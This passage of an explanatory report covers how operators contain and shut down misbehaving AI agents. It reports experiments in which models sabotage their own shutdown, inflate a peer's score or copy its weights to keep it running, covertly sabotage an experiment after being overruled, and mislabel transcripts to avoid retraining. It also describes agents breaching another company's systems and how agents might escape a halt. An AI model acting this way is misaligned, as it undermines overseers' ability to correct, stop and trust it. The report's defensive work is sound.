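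Ending a process also destroys any data held only in the computer's memory. OpenAI's agents encrypted some of the data they copied from Hugging Face. If the key to such a file is only in memory, a shutdown can leave investigators unable to read the file. Responders can avoid this by copying the memory first, if they can do so without giving the agents more time to act.

Waiting to stop the agents can quickly increase the damage. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse with further actions based on it.

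Ordinary trading software at the firm Knight Capital provided an extreme example on 1 August 2012, when it sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last, where old code caused the fault. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the same fault there.

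The trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The software did not adapt to anything the staff did. Knight could have disconnected it from the market while its staff looked for the fault, losing some business that morning.

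## What a kill switch cannot guarantee

Even a well-placed kill switch can fail because agents act to prevent the stop, or because something is running where the operator has no control. Researchers began studying the first problem long before anyone deployed agents at scale.

### The argument that agents will resist

The standard argument does not assume that an agent fears death. Stuart Russell's short version, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It has three premises:

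1. An agent that is pursuing a goal will do worse at it if someone stops the agent.
2. The agent can foresee the stop.
3. The agent has some means of affecting it.

If all three hold, an agent that chooses whatever best serves its goal will sometimes choose to interfere with the stop.

One objection is that some agents lose nothing by stopping, such as one that has finished its task or one whose goal includes obeying the operator. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) reply in *Corrigibility* that almost any goal is easier to achieve by continuing to run. Their claim concerns agents that maximise a fixed utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. It is less clear that the claim applies to language models, which take much of their goal from their instructions, and those instructions can include stopping.

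The operator can also keep the agent from foreseeing a shutdown by killing its process without warning. But an agent can prepare for its end without knowing when it will come. The agent that founded OpenAI's main message board did this when it handed its notes to a new agent before its own budget ran out.

Operators can prevent direct tampering by putting the switch where agents cannot reach it, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent could deceive the people who would press the switch, or build new agents that have no switch. For example, an agent that leaves an alarming detail out of a status report may delay a halt by hours.

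Even if all three premises hold, they give the agent only one reason to resist, and its training may have given it stronger reasons to comply. Researchers have tried to design agents that never have this reason to resist.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether a particular action would be good or bad. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

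Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the person, who knows which:

- Acting at once is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, because the person allows the good action and switches the robot off before the bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot in their model never does worse by leaving its off switch alone and deferring to a perfectly rational person, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out to be either good or bad.

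The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and people's mistakes can then outweigh it. If *p* is the probability that the action is good and *q* the probability that the person decides wrongly, deferring is worth 4*p*(1 − *q*) − 6(1 − *p*)*q*. The table shows how often the person can err before deferring stops being the best choice:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
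|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

If the person errs more than 40% of the time, the robot would switch itself off in the 50% row and bypass the person in the other rows. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In their own model, people err less often when more is at stake, which is more favourable to the person than a fixed error rate.

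Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's objection that a robot learning what people want gains nothing by deferring to them once it has learned all it can from them. If its conclusions are wrong at that point, it will no longer accept correction.

The game also reveals a problem for incident response. Responders are right to halt agents on suspicion, before they know whether an action is harmful, but this produces false alarms. A cautious operator therefore looks error-prone to a confident agent of this kind. However, the game assumes that the agent wants what is best for the person, whereas OpenAI's agents had learned to earn high scores on tasks. The game is better read as a design proposal than as a prediction of how those agents would behave.

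### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

An alternative is to make the agent indifferent to whether it is shut down or keeps running. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator or control the person, unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues analyzed an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has one utility function for normal work, *U*<sub>N</sub>, and another that rewards shutting down, *U*<sub>S</sub>. Simply switching from the first to the second when someone presses the button does not work. If the agent expects a utility of 10 from working and 1 from shutting down, it gains by preventing the press. If it expects 20 from shutting down, it gains by provoking someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful.

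Their formula therefore adds a correction to the value of shutting down:

correction = expected *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button − expected *U*<sub>S</sub> if someone does

If the work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, the correction is 9, so both outcomes are worth 10. If the value of the work later rises to 50, the correction rises to 49. The agent will not give up even a little value just to make the press more or less likely. After the press, the correction no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent scores highest by shutting down properly.

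Soares and colleagues found serious gaps in the proposal, one of which concerns anything the agent builds. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would reduce the value of its work from 10 to 9.9. The agent will leave that feature out, however dangerous the result, because the correction fully compensates it for a bad shutdown. The machinery could then keep moving after the operator stops the agent.

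The formula can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. If the agent gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But if the agent builds a device that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press becomes 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the device presses the button, so the formula rates building the device at 10, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

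Someone also has to define shutdown. An agent running a building site could endanger people if it immediately gave up control of its machines, but if it first had to dismantle everything it had started, it might stay active for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements.

Later work suggests that the difficulty is not limited to their formula. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving agents shutdown as their goal. Soares and colleagues had warned that such agents would manipulate people into stopping them, a danger the newer paper describes as less serious.

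Responders cannot apply any of these proposals during an incident, because today's language models have no explicit utility function to edit. Experiments are needed to find out how these models react to being stopped.

### The shutdown-resistance experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems in a sandbox with a command line. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. It could ask anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

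OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026). It sometimes did so even when instructed in advance to allow the shutdown. The wording of the instructions had a large effect. The model resisted less when they referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself", and models that already resisted did so more often when told they would never run again.

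A team at Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without specifying which mattered more. The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; the shutdown notice comes as a surprise | 7% |
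| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The 7% counts only the runs in which Gemini complied immediately. The team counted everything else as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early, so the other 93% were not necessarily sabotage. In a third of the failures in the surprise version, the model's reasoning considered whether the notice was part of the puzzle. When the model was warned in advance, there were far fewer failures, but its reasoning considered this possibility in 89% of them.

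The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarifications had reduced resistance without ending it, and the DeepMind team tested that wording and also found it less effective than theirs. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, used Palisade's software and measured actual sabotage. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With DeepMind's style of instructions, it never resisted in 100 runs.

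These follow-ups are strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive. If Gemini had one, the threat of being wiped should have produced at least some resistance. Gemini complied fully once it had finished the task, which suggests that the unfinished work caused its resistance.

But critics in the discussion of DeepMind's post replied that resisting a shutdown to finish a task is what the instrumental argument predicts. The two sides disagree about how reassuring the fix is. The DeepMind side thinks a model that stops resisting when told to is far less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own. Its critics expect longer training on difficult tasks to strengthen the reasoning behind the resistance, and they doubt that developers can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut.

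Operators should state in every agent's instructions that a stop overrides the task. They still need a technical measure to back up that instruction, because even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%. At that rate, about 30 agents in a deployment of 10,000 would resist a stop.

Other tests raised the same question about prompts. A commenter on the DeepMind post cited Anthropic's finding that most models in one of its simulations still resorted to blackmail when facing replacement, even without an assigned goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google DeepMind traced such findings largely to prompts that stressed the original goal's importance. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

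### Models that protect other models

In 2026 researchers led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would act to keep another model running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight did so in at least some runs, at rates of up to 99%, although nobody had instructed them to.

In one scenario described in the supplement to the follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, an agent at a fictional company grades the work of a second agent, the peer. Company policy requires shutting down the peer if it scores below a threshold, and its true score is below that threshold. The researchers checked whether the first agent inflated the score. In another, the agent moves files off a server before the server is closed, under a rule that excludes the file containing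 the peer's weights. The researchers checked whether the agent moved that file anyway.

The agent learned about the peer from a stored summary of their earlier games, which rated their trust at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. The models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

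Ambiguity could explain part of this too. The standard prompt encouraged the agents to keep working and said they didn't need permission, and copying a large file before a server closes might be ordinary caution. The follow-up therefore included versions without that encouragement, with explicit instructions to comply, and with a customer database in place of the weights. It reports that agents resisted against user instructions, and that the behaviour also occurred in two real agent programs, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Confusion about the task is a less convincing explanation for these results than for Palisade's.

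In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. In one simulation, a project lead at an AI company had overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other models' interventions were all open except one by Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 intervened in 7 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. The researchers found similar sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro when it ran as an OpenClaw agent facing shutdown.

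They also asked models to judge transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and to record whether that model had complied. Some judges learned that developers would use a "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, compared with 16.7% when the training effect was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving usable labels, often by refusing.

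Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, so the rates they found do not predict how often agents will behave like this at work. They ran each model only 20 times in the sabotage scenario, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that the scenario was a test in 12 of its runs. They chose the judges' transcripts to involve values that Claude models tend to defend, which makes comparisons with other companies' models unreliable.

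For responders, the peer-preservation results matter most in deciding who can order a stop. An operator that uses one model to monitor others should not let that model's verdict alone decide whether they keep running, especially if the monitor has information about what its verdict will trigger. Fixed rules, such as a limit on outbound connections, can start a halt without any model's judgement. A second monitor from another developer may help catch what the rules miss, but it may also protect the models it monitors, since the results cover several developers' models.

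All of this evidence comes from simulations, and the OpenAI incident adds little to it. The company reported no interference with the halt of 19 July, but the agents may have had no warning or time to respond.

### When the stop cannot reach everything

Queues, automatic restarts and gaps in the inventory can keep an agent's work going after a halt, even if the agent doesn't resist. That work is still inside the operator's systems, where responders can find it. An agent running on machines the operator doesn't control is harder to deal with.

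In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for catastrophic cases of this kind. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Responders need a plan to contain the systems and then remove the threat in cases where control can still be regained. No response will help if it can't, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. For example, power stations could keep a physical shutdown that software cannot bypass.

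Containment in this framework does not depend on finding every copy of an agent. It targets what the agents need to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures by how much they disrupt and by whether an AI system is deliberately undermining human control:

| Class | If the system is working against its operators | If control was lost by accident |
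|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1: significant limits | Shutting down computing clusters or parts of networks | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Cutting power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across countries |

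For accidents he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against an adversary, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If they lift containment earlier, a dormant copy could start again and restore the original danger.

An ordinary operator can take only Class 0 measures, which affect at most a single facility. OpenAI's response in July was a Class 0 measure. Class 1 measures require the cooperation of cloud companies, network providers and governments. Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests using a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause.

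The framework is least helpful at the start of an incident. It leaves out detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. The OpenAI incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, because nobody had directed the agents to attack, yet they worked around obstacles much as an adversary would. He also leaves open how countries would coordinate, which would be essential if agents had spread across several of them.

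### Whether any agent has sustained itself outside

An agent can survive a full halt by its operator only if it has a model to run, hardware to run it on and someone or something to pay for the electricity. These requirements give the operator some protection. Copying one terabyte of model weights, for example, would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second. The copy would need about 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights.

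Blocking an agent's model at its server would not stop the agent if its scaffold switched to a smaller, freely available model or to another company's service. The agent's notes would carry over, but the new model might be less capable or might not continue the misbehaviour.

There is no public evidence that any agent has sustained itself in either way. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that agents had already broken out of their operators' environments and into other organisations' systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical, though perhaps near. The OpenAI incident supports this distinction. Its agents used outside accounts for relays and storage, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that they communicated on more than ten other websites. But nothing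 in the published accounts suggests that their models ran anywhere except on servers OpenAI could shut down.

The peer-preservation tests show that models will sometimes copy weights to another server in a simulation. They provide little evidence about whether an agent could get a real copy past a company's defences and keep it running.

An escape might also go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint even on its own machines, and Reuters reported the additional websites only in September. A large model running elsewhere would be harder to hide than a few notes on a website, because it would occupy expensive hardware whose owner expects to be paid. A small model on a poorly monitored server might run for much longer before anyone noticed.

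## Choosing a measure before the facts are known

Responders have to choose a measure before they know much. In the first hour they may have one alert and a few log entries, but no idea how many agents are involved, what those agents have left behind, or whether the alert is a mistake. Security teams have long disagreed about whether to contain a problem at that point or learn more first.

### Observe first or contain at once

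*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (CISA advisory AA20-245A, 2020) makes the case for patience. In it, CISA and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise responders to collect logs and other evidence first, and then to take steps that don't alert the intruder.

They consider it a mistake to block an intruder's servers early, because the intruder can easily switch to new ones and the defenders then lose sight of the traffic. They also warn against early password resets. The intruder probably has several credentials, or even controls the system that manages them, and will use another, create a new one or forge one. An intruder who notices the response may also hide evidence or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware.

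Suppose an intruder has five ways into a network and the defenders have found two. If they close those two on Monday, the intruder still has three and now has a reason to use them. If they wait until Thursday, when they have found all five, they can close them all at once, but the intruder has had three more days inside.

The agencies recommended waiting in some cases, but they told organisations to patch known weaknesses in internet-facing devices immediately. If alerting the intruder would be a problem, they suggested reducing the affected accounts' privileges instead of revoking them. CISA (2020) has since archived its announcement of the advisory, with a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy. The notice covers the whole archive, so it doesn't show that the agency has abandoned the advice.

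Responders are under pressure to act faster because attackers use AI agents themselves. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert of 30 November 2026, concerns software in which agents automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, and found that these attackers use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but much faster and against more targets. It urges organisations to designate people who can carry out pre-approved and tested containment actions, and to practise saving evidence quickly.

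Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presents the CISA alert as a call for speed, although it does not tell responders to contain every intrusion immediately. But approval in advance is mainly useful when there is no time to ask for it. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, writes that an intrusion can now go from first foothold to data theft in minutes, too fast for a response that relies on people alone. Zorz quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who points out that a alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

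The two documents conflict less than they seem to, because they address opponents of different speeds. Waiting helps if the defenders discover the intruder's routes faster than the intruder adds new ones. Three more days may change little if a patient human intruder has already been in the network for months. But at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from one worker process to administrator-level access to a cluster of servers in less than 13 hours.

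NIST has leaned towards early containment since at least 2012. Its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the second revision of SP 800-61, called delayed containment dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. It accepted observation only if responders first consulted lawyers and then redirected the attacker into a sandbox. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), keeps the warning about delay but asks responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate.

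### Reasons for waiting when the agents are the operator's own

The 2020 advisory deals with intruders, and a defender can remove their access but can't switch off the intruders' own computers. An operator of AI agents can end the agents' processes and usually already has their logs, which weakens most of the reasons for waiting.

Unlike an intruder, an agent cannot react to the response once its process has ended, so the danger of warning it comes mainly from partial measures. A blocked agent receives an error message and may try something else or tell other agents about the block, as one did on OpenAI's message board when its Hugging Face credential stopped working. If the operator expects to halt the agents anyway, imposing small restrictions first only gives them more time and information.

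Losing sight of the activity is also less of a problem with AI agents. A defender who blocks an intruder's server may lose the best view of what the intruder is doing, but an operator who halts its own agents keeps their transcripts, the network logs and often their written reasoning. The operator can also rerun the task in a sealed environment to see what the agents do next. But this works only if the logs are complete and the agents could not alter them.

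Like an intruder, an agent may well have routes and credentials that the operator doesn't know about. This is a good reason not to close routes one at a time, but not a reason to delay a halt, because a stopped agent can't use any of its routes, even those the operator hasn't found. The routes remain a danger if something else is still running or when the agents start again.

The risk of provoking damage is harder to dismiss. NIST describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another computer. When responders disconnect the infected machine, the contact fails, and the program may then overwrite or encrypt the whole disk. An agent could leave behind a similar script, which would keep running after the agent stopped. The published accounts of the OpenAI incident mention no such trap, though the agents did leave other scripts running. Stopping the agents and every program they started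 reduces the risk.

Only the concern about evidence in memory applies unchanged to agents. But copying a typical machine's memory takes minutes at most, so this concern does not justify days of observation.

Waiting may also create a legal problem. NIST warned in 2012 that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly lets a compromise continue and the attacker uses its systems against others. An operator that watched its own agents attack another company would probably find the delay even harder to defend, because it could have stopped them.

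Observation is more useful to a defender who cannot stop the agents. Hugging Face was in this position in July. Its response fits the 2020 advice fairly well because it dealt with the entry paths, stolen credentials and outside base together.

An operator may also be unsure whether its own agents are responsible. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew only that someone or something had taken over the package server. Halting the agents also helps test whether they are responsible. If the activity stops when they do, they were probably the cause. If it continues, the team can look for a leftover program or a human intruder. However, a human intruder might notice the halt and react.

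### The 2012 criteria for containment

NIST's 2012 guide gave six criteria for choosing a containment strategy. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the 2025 revision replaced the list, but each one translates into a question about agents:

| Criterion in 2012 | Question for an operator of agents |
|---|---|
| Potential damage to and theft of resources | What can the agents reach, and could anyone reverse the harm? |
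| Need to preserve evidence | Would the measure destroy anything the operator hasn't saved? |
| Service availability | Who depends on these agents right now? |
| Time and resources needed | Can the person on call apply the measure within minutes? |
| Effectiveness | Would it contain the agents fully or only partly? |
| Duration | When will the measure end, and who will check it before then? |

NIST distinguished solutions by duration: an emergency workaround that responders remove after four hours, a workaround that lasts two weeks, and a permanent solution. The 2025 revision keeps duration as a factor and also suggests considering how critical the affected systems are, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover.

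The list has no rule for resolving conflicts between the criteria. The risk of further damage usually favours a halt, while the need to keep the service available favours a partial measure. NIST recommended settling the strategy for each major type of incident in advance, with clearly documented criteria. To do this, an operator needs some way to compare the downsides of each measure.

### A simple cost model

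Suppose a full halt costs *H* in lost work and disrupted services, and always works. A partial measure costs *P* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the agents cause harm at a rate of *h* per hour for the *D* hours it takes the operator to notice, and the operator then halts them anyway. The expected costs are:

- halting now: *H*
- trying the partial measure first: *P* + (1 − *p*)(*hD* + *H*)

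The halt has the lower expected loss when *P* + (1 − *p*)*hD* is greater than *pH*. The left side is the loss from the measure itself plus the expected harm from its possible failure. The right side is the expected loss avoided by not having to halt.

Take a halt that costs $200,000, and a partial measure that costs $10,000 and has a 70% chance of working. If it fails, the agents do $50,000 of harm an hour. The two options then cost the same when *D* is about 8.7 hours:

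| Hours until the operator notices a failure | Cost of halting now | Expected cost of trying the partial measure first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $85,000 |
| 4 | $200,000 | $130,000 |
| 8.7 | $200,000 | about $200,000 |
| 12 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 24 | $200,000 | $430,000 |

If the operator checks the agents thoroughly every four hours, it should try the partial measure. But if it would be applying the measure at nine in the evening and nobody will check until nine the next morning, it should halt the agents instead.

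The threshold depends heavily on the chance of success, rising to 34 hours at 90% and falling to 3.6 hours at 50%. Below 5%, the partial measure is not worth trying even if the operator would notice a failure instantly.

A block is less likely to hold as the number of agents grows. In the earlier model of agents searching for a substitute, each agent found one at a rate of 0.001 per hour. At that rate, a block has about a 70% chance of lasting a day against 15 independent agents, but only 9% against 100. With 100 agents, the partial measure is worth trying only if the operator would notice a failure within about 11 minutes.

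Operators may also underestimate *D*. After OpenAI's first clean-up, an agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to the problem came at 12:03 on 19 July, almost 276 hours later. If *D* were that long and the example's other figures stayed the same, a partial measure would need a 98.6% chance of success to be the better choice.

The hourly harm is probably the hardest figure to estimate, and it is a mistake to use the most likely value instead of the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agents do $5,000 of harm an hour and a 10% chance that they do $500,000. The average is $54,500 an hour, which gives a threshold of 8 hours. An operator who used the most likely value would get a threshold of 87 hours and wait far too long.

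### Irreversible and very large harms

The term *hD* fits harm that builds up steadily and ends when the operator steps in. But an agent that publishes customer records or deletes the only copy of a file can do all the damage in a moment, and noticing the damage sooner does not undo it.

To include this, let *L* be the size of a one-off loss and *q* the probability that it occurs if the partial measure fails. The expected cost of trying the partial measure first becomes:

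*P* + (1 − *p*)(*hD* + *qL* + *H*)

Suppose a failure carries a 1% chance of a $100 million loss. This adds $300,000 to the expected cost of the partial measure, and that amount alone is more than the cost of the halt. Even if the operator noticed every failure instantly, the partial measure would need a success rate above 84% to have a lower expected cost than the halt.

Expected cost is a poor guide when a loss could destroy the organisation, because money saved in earlier incidents can't make up for bankruptcy. For such losses, the operator should decide in advance to halt the agent on any credible sign of danger, without estimating probabilities during the incident.

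The operator should also count harm to outsiders, because an operator that counts only its own losses will halt too rarely. Hugging Face, for example, had to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of another company's agents.

A halt can cause irreversible harm too. If agents help dispatch ambulances, stopping them without a replacement could lead to deaths, and *H* has to include that risk. The same calculation may then favour a partial measure, or a short delay while people take over the work.

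### How Knight Capital's repair made things worse

In the model, a failed measure leaves the situation no worse than before. Knight Capital's losses of 1 August 2012 show why that assumption is risky. The SEC's 2013 order describes how the fault arose and how staff responded.

The fault was in software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock market. Knight's new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function the firm stopped using in 2003. The old function was still on all eight servers. On the one server without the new code, incoming orders with this setting switched the old function on again. It kept sending small orders without detecting that the market had already filled the customer's original order.

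An hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these 97 emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

While the staff searched for the cause during trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Reverting is a natural response when software fails after an update, but customers' orders still arrived with the reused setting, so the old function started on those seven servers too and the losses grew. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

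The SEC found that Knight had no adequate written procedures to guide its staff in such a situation. Knight relied on its technology team to diagnose and repair the system during live trading. The firm paid a $12 million penalty on top of its trading loss.

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it had almost no time to try a repair before disconnecting from the market. Suppose disconnecting would have cost $5 million in lost business, while removing the new code would have cost nothing and had a 70% chance of working. Trying the repair first would have been worthwhile only if staff could recognise a failure within 70 seconds. This calculation leaves out the chance that the repair would make matters worse.

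Operators of agents could make a similar mistake by returning to an older version of an agent's software, which might remove a safeguard along with the suspected fault. If responders don't yet know the cause, they should stop the agents before changing the software.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted a rule for this kind of uncertainty. If its security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The alerts come from monitors that examine agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify the teams within 30 minutes after such activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour.

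The rule makes a pause the default and requires evidence to keep the agents running. When the on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run did not need to be stopped, they had already traced the alert to real agent activity, so under the new rule they could not have dismissed it as false.

The rule might also have prevented much of what happened on 19 July. The first alert came at 12:03, so the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets and five hours before responders began stopping runs. Even if the notification had taken another 30 minutes, the pause would have come before the agents read the secrets.

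But at 12:33 the responders might not have known what to pause. The alert pointed to the package server, and they connected it to ExploitGym only later. The deadline is therefore more useful if the operator also sets a default scope, such as every workload that can reach the affected system. This would interrupt more harmless work, but the responders could resume each workload once they had cleared it.

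### A false alarm

Suppose a monitor flags 200 agents at 02:00 for opening a folder of passwords. By 02:30 the engineer on call still can't tell whether the passwords are real, so she pauses the agents. At 05:00 a colleague confirms that the passwords are dummies that another team planted for a test.

The pause lost 500 hours of agent time, which cost $10,000 at $20 an hour. If the alert had been real and the agents had carried on until 05:00, they would have done $125,000 of damage at $50,000 an hour. The engineer's decision to pause was therefore reasonable if more than 8% of alerts like this one are real, even though this one turned out to be false.

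Letting possibly dangerous agents run for the first half-hour makes sense if most alerts are false and staff can dismiss them quickly. Suppose five in every 100 alerts are real, and staff can dismiss 76 of the 95 false ones within 30 minutes. At the start, the chance that an alert is real is 5%, which is too low to justify a pause. After 30 minutes, 24 alerts remain and five are real, so the chance that a remaining alert is real has risen to 21%.

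Over the 100 alerts, waiting half an hour costs $125,000 in harm from the five real ones. Pausing the agents for that half-hour on every alert would cost $200,000 in lost work. If the harm were ten times as high, waiting would cost $1.25 million, and it would be much better to pause at once and investigate afterwards. The deadline should therefore depend on the kind of alert. The engineer should pause agents immediately if they may be attacking another company, but can take longer over agents that may be cheating on a test.

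False alarms may also lead staff who have paused harmless work many times to start dismissing alerts without checking them properly. An operator can limit this by saving agents' work often and by not blaming staff for pauses that prove unnecessary.

### Automatic termination and earlier warning

A deadline does not help if nobody answers the page. OpenAI is developing automatic termination, so the default will no longer depend on someone responding. If the paging system fails, automatic termination could end harmless evaluations, but the operator can usually run those again.

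NIST also recommends considering automatic containment, such as halting an infected container, and says people should still be able to choose containment measures themselves. This combination suits agents well because software can quickly stop an agent that crosses a clear boundary, and people can handle ambiguous cases and order a broader halt.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But a company that improves its monitors after an incident already knows what that incident looked like, so detecting it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. Outside testers have found gaps in this kind of monitoring.

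Someone would also have had to act on an earlier page for it to help, and the 27 June warning, two weeks before the breach, did not lead to a stop.

### Who has the authority to stop the agents

OpenAI plans to define the response, and the teams that must take part, for each level of severity of the behaviour. It is drawing up triggers for escalation that include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around another organisation's security. It also intends to specify who may stop activity and approve a restart, and who coordinates the notification of affected outsiders.

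Including several teams addresses a weakness, because in early July the leaders of the response did not know about the message board that other staff had seen. But if every team has to agree before anyone can stop the agents, consultation could use up the 30 minutes. It would be safer to let any team order a pause and require agreement among the teams only to end it.

The FBI gives similar advice to organisations facing outside attackers. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens summarises the approach to speed in the FBI's new programme, Countershift, as deciding in advance who has the authority to act, then giving those people the means to do so.

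The person with authority to stop systems also needs to know which ones are safe to stop. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told Zurier that someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at two in the morning may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. An operator whose agents support an essential service should test in advance what can be safely turned off and give the person on call a list.

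## Preserving evidence, cleaning up and deciding to restart

After stopping the agents, responders have to find out what happened, remove what the agents left behind and decide when work may resume. All three tasks depend on records, and halting the agents can destroy some of them.

### What to save

Security teams usually collect first whatever will disappear first. For agents, the order is roughly this:

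| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of running processes | Decryption keys, open connections, programs that exist nowhere else | Ending the process |
| The agent's disk | Files the agent wrote or downloaded | Deletion of the sandbox when the run ends |
| Messages between agents | Who shared a method or credential, and who read it | Closing or emptying the channel |
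| Transcripts and tool logs | What the model received, reasoned and did | Automatic deletion after a set period |
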